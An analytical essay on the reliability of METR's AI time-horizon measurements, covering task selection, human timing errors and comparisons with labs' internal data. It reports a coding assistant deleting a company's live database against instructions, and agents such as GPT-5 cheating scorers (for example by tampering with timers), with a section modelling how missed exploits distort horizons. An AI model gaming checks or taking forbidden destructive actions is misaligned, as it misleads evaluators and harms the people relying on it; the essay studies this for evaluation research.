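A pass rate counts all failures equally. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. A pass rate would count that the same as a formatting mistake. They measure the severity of failures separately and leave it out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. A pass rate also doesn't measure whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and flags its own failures may be safer to use than one that succeeds 99% of the time and never flags them.

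The bound from the rule of three applies only to work like the tasks in the sample. CORE-Bench has a separate set of 19 tasks that extends the benchmark to fields such as physics and engineering, but a perfect score on that set would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 15%. Humanity's Last Exam consists of single questions answered without tools, so it does not measure how reliably an agent works over many steps.

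Memorized answers can also raise the score. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions. The repaired SWE-Bench Pro stops agents from looking up solutions during the test, but the agents may still remember them from training.

A suite of short tasks also cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do, because two models that each fail one ten-minute task in a thousand may differ greatly in their ability to complete a month-long project.

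## How the choice of tasks shapes the result

A score applies only to work that resembles the tasks in the suite, whatever success rate evaluators require. Evaluators can't draw those tasks at random from all the work people do, because most work is hard to turn into a test. A usable task has to meet several requirements, each of which excludes some abilities. It has to be self-contained, gradable by software, affordable to run, possible for a person to finish, and hard for today's models but not impossible for next year's.

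### What gets into a suite

METR's tasks are self-contained so that someone who has never seen the project can attempt them. They therefore don't test the skills of a person who knows an organization, such as remembering why a colleague wrote some code in an odd way, or asking what a vague request means. In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa points out that most projects lasting months require collaboration, and that METR has no tasks in which the agent goes back and forth with a person. He says the suite can't be used to determine whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with a manager's usual feedback.

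Automatic grading excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgement, such as choosing a research direction, and work whose quality becomes clear only later, such as writing code that other people can still modify in five years. When METR added some judgement-heavy tasks in November 2026, models did worse on them than on coding, according to Newsroom America.

Cost and time also limit which tasks a suite can include. At six to eight runs per task, testing one model on TH1.1's 228 tasks takes roughly 1,400 to 1,800 runs. Tasks that need a large computing cluster, a laboratory or a month of waiting for users' reactions would be too expensive or slow to repeat that often. This is a serious gap in tests of AI research, where some of the most important decisions concern training runs that even a developer can afford only once.

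METR also needs to know how long each task takes a person, which favours tasks that one person can finish within a few days. This excludes team projects and tasks that no person can do, so a model gets no credit for abilities that people lack. METR does not apply the timing requirement strictly, and in the original suite Kwa and colleagues used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks without a human baseline.

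Difficulty is the hardest aspect of a task to choose neutrally. Kwa says METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. That leaves out easy tasks, which would reveal reliability problems, and projects far beyond any current model. Choosing tasks this way can also bias the results, even though METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models. Kwa and colleagues raise this objection to benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers selected questions that the best models of the time got wrong, which makes models look worse compared with people.

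Selecting tasks this way can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and a developer keeps only the tasks it fails on one attempt. About 50 tasks remain, and the model's recorded score on them is zero. On a second attempt, the same model will score about 50%. The effect on METR's tasks would be smaller, because models tend to pass or fail a given task consistently.

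### The 14 tasks of 2025

For most of 2025, the best models had 50% horizons between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Six of them took people between two and four hours, and most of those were capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges.

The post argues that a developer could easily game such a suite. METR had published a short description of each HCAST task, so a developer could write or buy training tasks on the same topics. With so few tasks near the horizon, solving one or two more would lengthen it noticeably. The author doesn't accuse any developer of doing this on purpose, but objects that METR was measuring exactly what developers were working on. Developers already had good reasons to train their models in programming and machine learning, and OpenAI had openly targeted such skills in its Codex models.

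The same shortage of tasks could make a model look weaker than it is. The author suspects that Anthropic avoided training Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hacking for safety reasons. If so, its failures on a few security challenges shortened its horizon, which many readers took as a measure of general programming ability.

The post also claims that METR's method almost guarantees an exponential trend. Its author took each model's overall accuracy, assumed a slope of 0.7 for all of them, and got much the same trend without knowing which tasks each model had solved.

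A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, fitted a different curve to the same data and found that horizons still grew exponentially. The employee attributed this to each doubling in task length containing roughly the same number of tasks, while models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. The new fit answers the complaint about the logistic curve, but the explanation supports the author's point that a time horizon is largely a conversion of the overall score. Another commenter put Opus 4.5's score at 75% and GPT-5's at 70%, a difference of five percentage points that corresponds to a doubling of the horizon.

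One of the time-horizon paper's authors also replied. He disagreed with some of the post's claims but agreed that the number and distribution of tasks were among the method's main limitations.

### Removing the public tasks

Comparing models' results on public and private tasks can reveal gaming. Of TH1.1's 228 tasks, 34 are public: 28 from HCAST, one from SWAA and all five from RE-Bench. The public listings include a request that developers not train on these tasks. In his March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry recalculated every model's horizon using only the private tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, some up and some down, so there was little sign that models in general had learned the public tasks.

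Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Barry traced the drop to a handful of tasks by comparing the model with its predecessor. These are the public tasks that Opus 4.6 solved more often:

| Public task | Source | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Getting a language model to solve contest problems in Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
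| Predicting good settings for a large training run from small ones | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model with faulty embeddings | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |
| Finding the formula behind a set of data | HCAST | 0% | 83% |

Barry attributes the drop almost entirely to the four RE-Bench tasks. The gains on them add up to fewer than three extra tasks solved, but each task takes a person about eight hours, and the suite has few tasks that long.

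Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are probably legitimate. RE-Bench tasks ask the agent to optimize something measurable, and Opus 4.6 is especially good at such work, including in Anthropic's own tests. Barry suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a time horizon.

METR could reasonably have used only private tasks from the beginning. Opus 4.6's horizon would then have appeared about a third longer than Opus 4.5's published horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. On METR's chart, it was more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's.

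Barry's check can detect a model that has memorized public tasks, but not one whose developer trained it on thousands of similar tasks, because that training would raise scores on the private tasks too. Whether it should count as gaming depends on how the score is used. If the model has really become better at optimizing code, an evaluator who wants an upper bound on that skill should include the improvement, but one who wants to know about technical work in general would overestimate the model.

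### Other domains and messier work

A model's horizon can differ greatly between kinds of work. Kwa reports that when METR applied its method to other benchmarks in 2025, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons in visual computer use, where an agent operates programs by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at processing images. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have had one of one to three minutes in computer use. If both horizons doubled every 131 days, computer use would be about two years behind.

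Kwa also puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

In some domains, a time horizon may not describe performance at all. SWE-Lancer consists of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs that paid more than $1 million in total. OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it. Pay should be a fair guide to how many hours a job takes, and models usually succeed less often at longer tasks. Kwa says he still doesn't know why that pattern didn't appear here.

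METR has also compared tasks within its own suite. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of similar length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

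This suggests that cleaner tasks make models look more capable without making progress look much faster. But even the messiest tasks in the suite were self-contained and had an automatic scorer, so progress could still be slower on work that METR could not include.

### Passing the tests and finishing the job

The method of scoring can change the result even when the task stays the same. METR (2025) had agents try to resolve 18 issues from two large open-source software projects. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. METR scored the agents' work first with the original programmer's tests, and then by having people review the whole change. The agents did worse under human review.

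A program can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. Tests check whether the code behaves as the programmer expected, but a reviewer may also want readable code, accurate documentation and new tests that cover the change. The study covered only 18 issues, 15 of them from the same project, so it can't show how much test results and reviewers' judgments differ in software work generally.

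The more appropriate score depends on the question. Human review better predicts how much work a company can hand over to agents, because someone has to fix whatever the agent leaves unfinished. An attacker, however, has no reason to care whether a program is well documented, so the automatic score may be more accurate as an upper bound on hacking ability.

### Why gradable tasks resemble training tasks

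Automatic scoring also makes a suite's tasks similar to the ones developers use to train their models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A training task needs instructions, a place for the solution and a scorer. A METR task has the same three parts, so anyone who can build tasks for evaluation can also build them for training.

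Checkable tasks are natural targets for this kind of training, as Epoch AI points out in an analysis of whether AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures around when reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Kwa concludes that evaluators would have to build more realistic training environments than developers do if they want gradable tasks that do not overestimate a model's real-world performance at all. Developers have far more money for this than a non-profit such as METR. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't solve the problem, because a developer can train a model on the same kind of work without seeing the tasks themselves.

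Models may be outgrowing suites of gradable tasks partly because training is most effective on the work those suites cover. If so, high scores on a saturated suite would be weaker evidence of models' abilities on other work than they seem.

### Runs that exploit the scorer

Training against a scorer rewards whatever gets a passing score, including tricks. For example, an agent told to make a program faster might tamper with the timer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR again examined the model's reasoning and also considered what OpenAI had told METR about pressures during training.

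METR's reviewers do not count runs in which the agent cheated as successes, but an evaluator who rejects such a run must still decide whether to count it as a failure or exclude it. Counting it as a failure may understate the agent's ability, since the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding it may overstate that ability, since cheating helps an agent most on tasks it would otherwise fail.

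The curve from METR's method shows roughly how much this can matter. Suppose a model has a true 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. If it exploits the scorer in a tenth of the runs it would otherwise fail, and reviewers miss all of these, its measured 50% horizon will be about 17 hours. If it instead exploits the scorer in a tenth of the runs it could have passed honestly, and reviewers count them all as failures, its measured horizon will be about 8 hours.

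Real exploits are unlikely to be spread so evenly. They may be more common on optimization tasks, such as those that make up RE-Bench, where the score is a number that the agent can sometimes manipulate. When a horizon is near the ceiling, a few eight-hour tasks can move it a lot, as Opus 4.6's results show, so missing even a few exploits on those tasks could have a large effect.

### The dispute over work inside the labs

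In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how agents performed in their own researchers' daily work, so benchmark results could be compared with performance on tasks that nobody had designed as tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data indicate for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's indicate.

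Naam calculated his benchmark time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks; METR did not measure them. For the best models on 1 September 2026, his conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

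OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the company's method in September. An AI classifier examined researchers' sessions with coding agents and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. It updated the method for a second report in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results. The first two rows below show the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The horizons come from drawing METR's logistic curve through each pair of figures, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its time range on a logarithmic scale.

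| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These rough estimates support part of Naam's case. The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to his figure of 12 minutes, and it barely grew in seven months. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon had grown much more slowly than the forecasts implied. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 131-day doubling time on METR's suite.

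The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to small changes in the results, because agents succeeded less than half the time in both groups of tasks. If the October result for the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, more than twice the actual estimate. The 50% horizon would have changed by only 11 minutes.

Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. Opus 4.6 had a measured 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes in February. If that had doubled every 131 days, it would have reached about three and a half hours by 1 September, roughly 17 times OpenAI's internal figure. Naam's 26.7 hours is nearly eight times that projection, and TH1.1 has too few long tasks to check Naam's figure.

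The remaining difference is hard to interpret because the two kinds of figure have little in common beyond the unit:

| | METR's suite | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Fixed, and the same for every model | Whatever researchers chose to give the agents |
| Human time | Measured where possible, on people new to the project | Estimated |
| Judge of success | A scorer written for the task | An AI classifier |
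| Human help | None | Available, but a task with any intervention does not count as unaided success |

Much of the difference could come from whose time the human estimates describe. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. This could explain the gap between OpenAI's results and METR's trend only if OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who knows the project well. In that case, a 12-minute task might take a newcomer between one hour and three and a half hours, and the upper figure would close the gap.

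Interventions also lower the internal figures. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Some of those agents would have failed without help, but others might have recovered if the researcher had waited, and agents on METR's suite always get that chance.

The success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Between August and October, agents succeeded without intervention 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, and the success rate would then understate the improvement.

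In an addendum, Naam responds to critics who object, among other things, that researchers sometimes give agents impossible tasks. Such tasks are the internal equivalent of label noise. If a fifth of the tasks at each length were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time at any length, however capable it was.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR has seen internal evidence from Anthropic, but because of the company's redactions, outsiders cannot tell whether it is far ahead.

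Another measure of real work gives more favourable results. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change that OpenAI accepted into its Codex software. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor's changes would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. But this measure counts only accepted work, and people may have guided the agents at every step. It therefore covers what people and agents produce together, not what agents can finish alone, which is what interests Naam.

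Naam has a good case against forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of project a researcher can delegate without supervision. His ratios are weaker evidence that METR mismeasured performance on its own tasks, because most of the gap could come from extrapolation and from different ways of estimating human time.

Internal data would also be a poor replacement for a task suite when evaluators need an upper bound on what agents can do. Researchers at OpenAI give agents the work they want done, with ordinary effort and tools, and few would ask for the dangerous projects that safety policies are meant to rule out.

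## Human working time as a scale of difficulty

The gap between METR's suite and OpenAI's internal data depended partly on whose working time was used to measure task length. METR's scale has a similar problem, because any error in the human working times carries over into the time horizons.

### How METR sets a task's length

METR recruits professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them as they attempt the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that each task typically gets about four attempts. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If two people finish a task in two hours and eight hours, its recorded length is √(2 × 8), or four hours, whereas the ordinary average would be five. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa says that ordinary averages would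 make the times about 25% longer. He adds that top engineers, such as those at AI developers, would be faster than the people METR timed.

If nobody has attempted or finished a task, a researcher estimates how long it takes, sometimes after consulting an expert. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, or about 66 of 228, have no usable measured time. METR relied on estimates for 84% of the tasks of eight hours or more, compared with about a fifth of the shorter ones. It measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, while the previous version had measured times for six, with fewer than half as many long tasks.

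### The size of the errors

Alexander Barry estimated both kinds of error in his March 2026 note for METR. For the measured times, he compared how long different people took to complete the same task. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length. Barry's figures imply that averaging four successful attempts would bring 80% of recorded lengths within a factor of about 1.6.

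Barry checked the researchers' estimates against tasks that people completed after a researcher had guessed the length. About 80% of the guesses were within a factor of 4, so a task estimated at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours or 64 hours.

Even this may be optimistic for the longest tasks. Barry could check a guess only if somebody had finished the task, and people had finished very few of the long ones. Researchers may guess less accurately for tasks that nobody has completed.

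### Why the longest tasks are probably too long on paper

A task can be among the longest in a suite because it is long or because someone overestimated its length. The longest recorded lengths are therefore too high on average, even if researchers overestimate and underestimate equally often.

For example, suppose a suite's tasks have a median true length of one hour, and about two thirds take between 12 minutes and five hours. If researchers' guesses are as noisy as Barry found, and both lengths and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best estimate of the true length of a task listed at 24 hours is about nine hours. If the 24-hour figure came from four successful attempts instead of a guess, the best estimate would be about 20 hours. The correction would be smaller if researchers already adjusted their guesses towards typical lengths when unsure.

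These overestimates inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models, which get credit for a day's work when they finish a shorter task. Errors in either direction also weaken the measured link between task length and success. This flattens the fitted curve, which tends to raise these models' 50% horizons further.

In one of two corrections, Barry treated every task listed at more than eight hours as an eight-hour task, since he was fairly confident that several tasks really take that long. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some were still above eight hours, so Barry concluded that gross overestimates of long tasks were not producing the high figures. The cap does not correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task listed at six.

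The other correction was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It adds more errors to the task lengths, because the existing errors are unknown and can't be removed. Barry created 200 altered datasets at each of several noise levels, refitted the curves, and measured how the horizons changed as the noise increased. He then extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. If doubling the variance of the errors multiplies a horizon by some factor, the corrected horizon is the original divided by that factor. For Claude Opus 4.6 the factor was about 1.57, which reduces the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

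Barry repeated the correction with other curves and with only the private tasks:

| Curve | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, uncorrected | After SIMEX | After SIMEX, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Success capped at 99.5% | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

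The three curves' estimates for Opus 4.6 differ by more than three and a half hours before the correction and by less than one hour after it. Much of the original difference may therefore come from how errors in task lengths affect each curve.

The size of the correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as he thought the data already contained, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. He could not rule out any correction between zero and a 60% reduction. For models before Opus 4.5, SIMEX made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon, so the problem mainly affects measurements of models near the ceiling.

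### Failed attempts and systematic errors

People often failed METR's tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty, but a failed attempt can still help estimate a task's length. If three people finish in two, three and four hours, the recorded length is the geometric mean of their times, 2.9 hours. If a fourth person works for six hours without finishing, the task would have taken that person more than six hours. Counting even six hours for that person would raise the length to about 3.5 hours.

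In a reanalysis published in November 2026, ErnestScribbler included the failed attempts, which raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Barry's correction, by contrast, lowers them. If the two corrections can simply be multiplied, applying both to Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of roughly 10 to 11 hours, fairly close to METR's published figure. The match would be a coincidence, because METR's standard method makes neither correction.

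The reanalysis also allowed for random error in the human times, which made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. The increase is small because random errors partly cancel out across many tasks.

A systematic error does not cancel out. If everyone METR timed was unusually slow, every task would look longer than it is and every model more capable than it is. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could really be five hours or 28, but the doubling time would barely change.

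METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time. Those people would finish the hardest tasks faster than the people who did the easier ones would, compressing the top of the scale. Models would then be improving faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

### Where longer does not mean harder

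Even perfectly measured times would not guarantee that a longer task is harder for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 by estimating each task's difficulty from which AIs had solved it, together with its length and its task family. Leaving out some details, their model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, α is the AI's ability, and β is a slope shared by all AIs. The function f converts a task's human time, t, into difficulty. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line on a logarithmic time scale, so each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend but never slope downwards.

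The fitted line was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Within that stretch, human time is a poor predictor of whether an AI will succeed. When METR switched to TH1.1, for example, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, even though tasks of those two lengths are about equally hard for AI.

A tenfold gain in horizon can therefore reflect a smaller improvement in ability in that range than elsewhere. Suppose each doubling in task length adds one unit of difficulty outside the flat stretch and only 0.2 units inside it. Lengthening a horizon from two minutes to 30 would then take about 0.8 units of extra ability. The same improvement elsewhere on the scale would lengthen a horizon by only about 70%.

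The flat stretch mainly affects older models. Nguyen and Fithian's horizon estimates differed most from METR's for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores, α, without converting them to human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own horizon estimates did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of rising ability even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

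Human time predicts AI success well across TH1.1 as a whole, but less well for some other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded from its main analysis any benchmark where doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half the models. Nguyen and Fithian report that the relationship was weak for video understanding, and that Mertens and colleagues later found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

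Nobody knows the shape of the line relating difficulty to human working time beyond 30 hours, where TH1.1 ends. If it is flat there, a small improvement could extend a model's horizon from one week to several months. If it is steep, models could improve a lot with little change in their horizons. Nguyen and Fithian warn that a method that assumes a straight line would detect neither pattern.

### Tasks of weeks and months

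Cotra gives a reason to expect difficulty to level off for the longest tasks. She argues that a typical one-hour task, such as debugging a failing test, is almost impossible to divide because each step depends on the ones before it. A month-long software project usually can be divided, and a project of several person-years nearly always should be. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others.

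Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and splitting a six-month project into pieces that workers could do without that understanding might itself take two months. She still thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than human teams do.

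Her METR colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. METR's present scale would give the same length to two projects that would each take one person 1,000 hours, or about six months. But one might consist of 25 separate 40-hour pieces, which a team could finish in about a week, while the other might be a proof in which every step depends on the last, so extra people would hardly help.

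Collecting human times also becomes harder. Few people have the skills for a specialized project lasting months, and having several of them do the same project separately is rarely practical. Without repeated attempts, METR cannot tell whether a recorded time is typical. Most such projects are collaborative, so their length also depends on how quickly colleagues reply and how much they help. Newsroom America reports that METR already relies on estimates for the longest tasks in its November 2026 update.

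Human success rates also matter more on long projects. Suppose ten researchers each spend a year on a problem and one of them solves it. METR's rule counts only successful attempts, so it would record the task as one year long, although the solution took ten years of labour. An AI that solved such problems half the time would be far more reliable than the researchers, but its 50% horizon would be only one year. Evaluators would need to know how often people succeed, and METR's data on this are poor even for shorter work, partly because of METR's pay scheme.

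The 2025 essay *The "Length" of "Horizons"* objects more broadly that tasks can be difficult in too many different ways to compare by how long they take. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but the essay argues that it makes no sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard.

One reply to the essay was that METR had found an empirical regularity, which can be useful without a theory of difficulty. That is a reasonable defence of the scale for software tasks lasting minutes or hours, where METR can check that longer tasks are generally harder. It gives little support to a claim such as "this model has a three-year horizon", because nobody has tested the regularity on tasks that long.

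### The trend and the single value

Kwa considers the growth rate more important than any one model's horizon, and the growth rate is also much less sensitive to these errors. If every task length were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the horizons would be off by 1.2 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the date at which models reach a given horizon would move by about five months, but the growth rate would stay the same.

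An error that grows with task length changes the measured growth rate, but only modestly if it is spread over the whole scale. Suppose the recorded lengths are correct for the shortest tasks and three times too long for tasks 10,000 times longer. Between those two points, a model's true horizon would double 13.3 times and its recorded horizon 14.9 times, so growth would appear about 12% too fast.

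The rate over a short recent period is less secure. Kwa credits Cunningham with pointing out that a systematic error in the long tasks, most of which have no measured times, could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025. The move to TH1.1 shows how much the choice of suite can matter:

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
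| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures since 2019 agree partly because METR used the same estimates for the earliest models in both. Over the shorter periods, changing the suite reduced the doubling time by about a fifth.

METR's study of other domains also found exponential growth, though at different rates. A critic writing on the AI news site Transformer argues that this is weak confirmation because the results may share the same errors. Annotators guessed many of the human times in those benchmarks, and developers train their models heavily for all of them.

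A reliable record of past growth also doesn't determine future growth. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 results. The curves matched the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa gives a similar example from the AI Futures timelines model, a forecast of when AI will automate coding. Changing one assumption, about how quickly horizon growth will speed up, can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

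A model's results can be useful even without a precise time horizon. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that are estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Some of those tasks may be shorter than estimated, but the result is good evidence that the model can sometimes do software work that takes a person many hours.

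The exact figure of 12 hours is much less well supported. The same test results give Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 5 to 18 hours, depending on how an analyst treats the private tasks, the noise in the task lengths and the failed human attempts. That range does not include the uncertainty from having so few long tasks.

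## Building new and harder tasks

TH1.1 measured the strongest models poorly mainly because they failed so few of its tasks, and the obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. METR has enlarged its suite twice, and each time it could measure stronger models. But long tasks are expensive, and models improved a great deal while METR was preparing them.

### What long tasks cost

Chan considers a modest extension in which METR adds 50 new tasks of 32 hours each and has two people complete every one. That would take 50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours of specialist work, which Chan thinks could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting payment for writing and checking the tasks. When GPQA came out, its cost of about $100,000 shocked many academics.

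A million dollars for 3,200 hours is over $300 an hour, which is a lot even for specialists. But METR also pays for attempts that fail. If half succeeded and failures took as long as successes, METR would pay for 6,400 hours, at about $160 an hour.

The cost of timing people rises in proportion to the length of the tasks:

| Length of each task | Hours to time 50 tasks twice | Cost at Chan's rate |
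|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 800 | $250,000 |
| 32 hours | 3,200 | $1 million |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 16,000 | $5 million |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 200,000 | $63 million |

If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, the tasks evaluators need will get about seven times longer each year, and the cost of timing them will rise just as fast.

Time is a separate problem from money. A 32-hour attempt takes four working days, so 100 people working at once could finish Chan's baselines within a week. Most of the delay would come from writing the tasks, finding the people and fixing whatever was broken. With year-long tasks, the attempts would cause the delay, since hiring more people doesn't make each attempt shorter. The best models' horizon would have grown sevenfold by the time the results came in.

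Evaluators can avoid most of the cost of timing people by estimating task lengths. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of the 50 tasks and its curve has a slope of 0.6. If METR knew the task lengths exactly, it could determine the model's horizon to within a factor of about 2.5 in each direction. With guesses as noisy as those Barry studied, the factor would be about 2.6, because random errors mostly cancel out across 50 tasks. Timing people therefore mainly protects against guesses that are all wrong in the same direction. Timing ten of the tasks would cost a fifth as much and would reveal a shared error of more than about a factor of two.

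Thomas Kwa expects the cost of new tasks to grow exponentially while their validity, or how well they represent real work, falls. METR's tasks, for example, leave out collaboration, which matters more on longer projects. One contributor, however, found a 20-hour task easy to make. Both could be right, because writing a task is different from establishing how hard it is. The task "Write a C compiler" takes one sentence to state, and a program can check the result by compiling existing code with it. It is much harder to find out how long a skilled person would need, or whether the scorer would reject a good solution.

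Evaluators also have to guess how strong models will be when a suite is finished. Around the end of 2025, one commentator extended the trend from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and expected models to reach an eight-hour horizon in September 2026. Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February 2026, so a team that had planned its new tasks around the forecast would have been seven months late.

### How METR built TH1.1

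Much of the work of extending a task suite is repairing the tasks already in it. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and released TH1.1 ten months later. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the suite from 170 to 228. It also updated 53 tasks, changing the definition of 27, the human time estimate of 13, and both for another 13. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scorers, and others were easy for an agent to exploit. In all, METR removed or changed 68 of its original 170 tasks, or 40%.

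All 73 added tasks came from HCAST, which METR already had. They were not in the original study but had since passed METR's quality checks. Using them probably took less work than inventing 73 new ones, but a supply of nearly finished tasks eventually runs out.

With more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. On a logarithmic scale, the upper half of the interval shrank by 44%. If precision depended only on the number of long tasks, it would have shrunk by about 33%.

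The gain did not extend to Opus 4.6, which could already do most of the added tasks. The upper end of its interval was about five times the estimate.

Changing the suite also changed the measured horizons of existing models. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. To compare old and new models fairly, METR has to run both on the new suite, but it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to their scaffold. METR left out others because they were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

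METR explained in its February 2026 report that it had to build more tasks because most of those used for its original time horizons had taken contractors eight hours or less.

### Long tasks that models finish early

METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a benchmark of longer software tasks in which an agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. Models solved part of it while it was still in development, and Chan fears the same will happen to other new suites.

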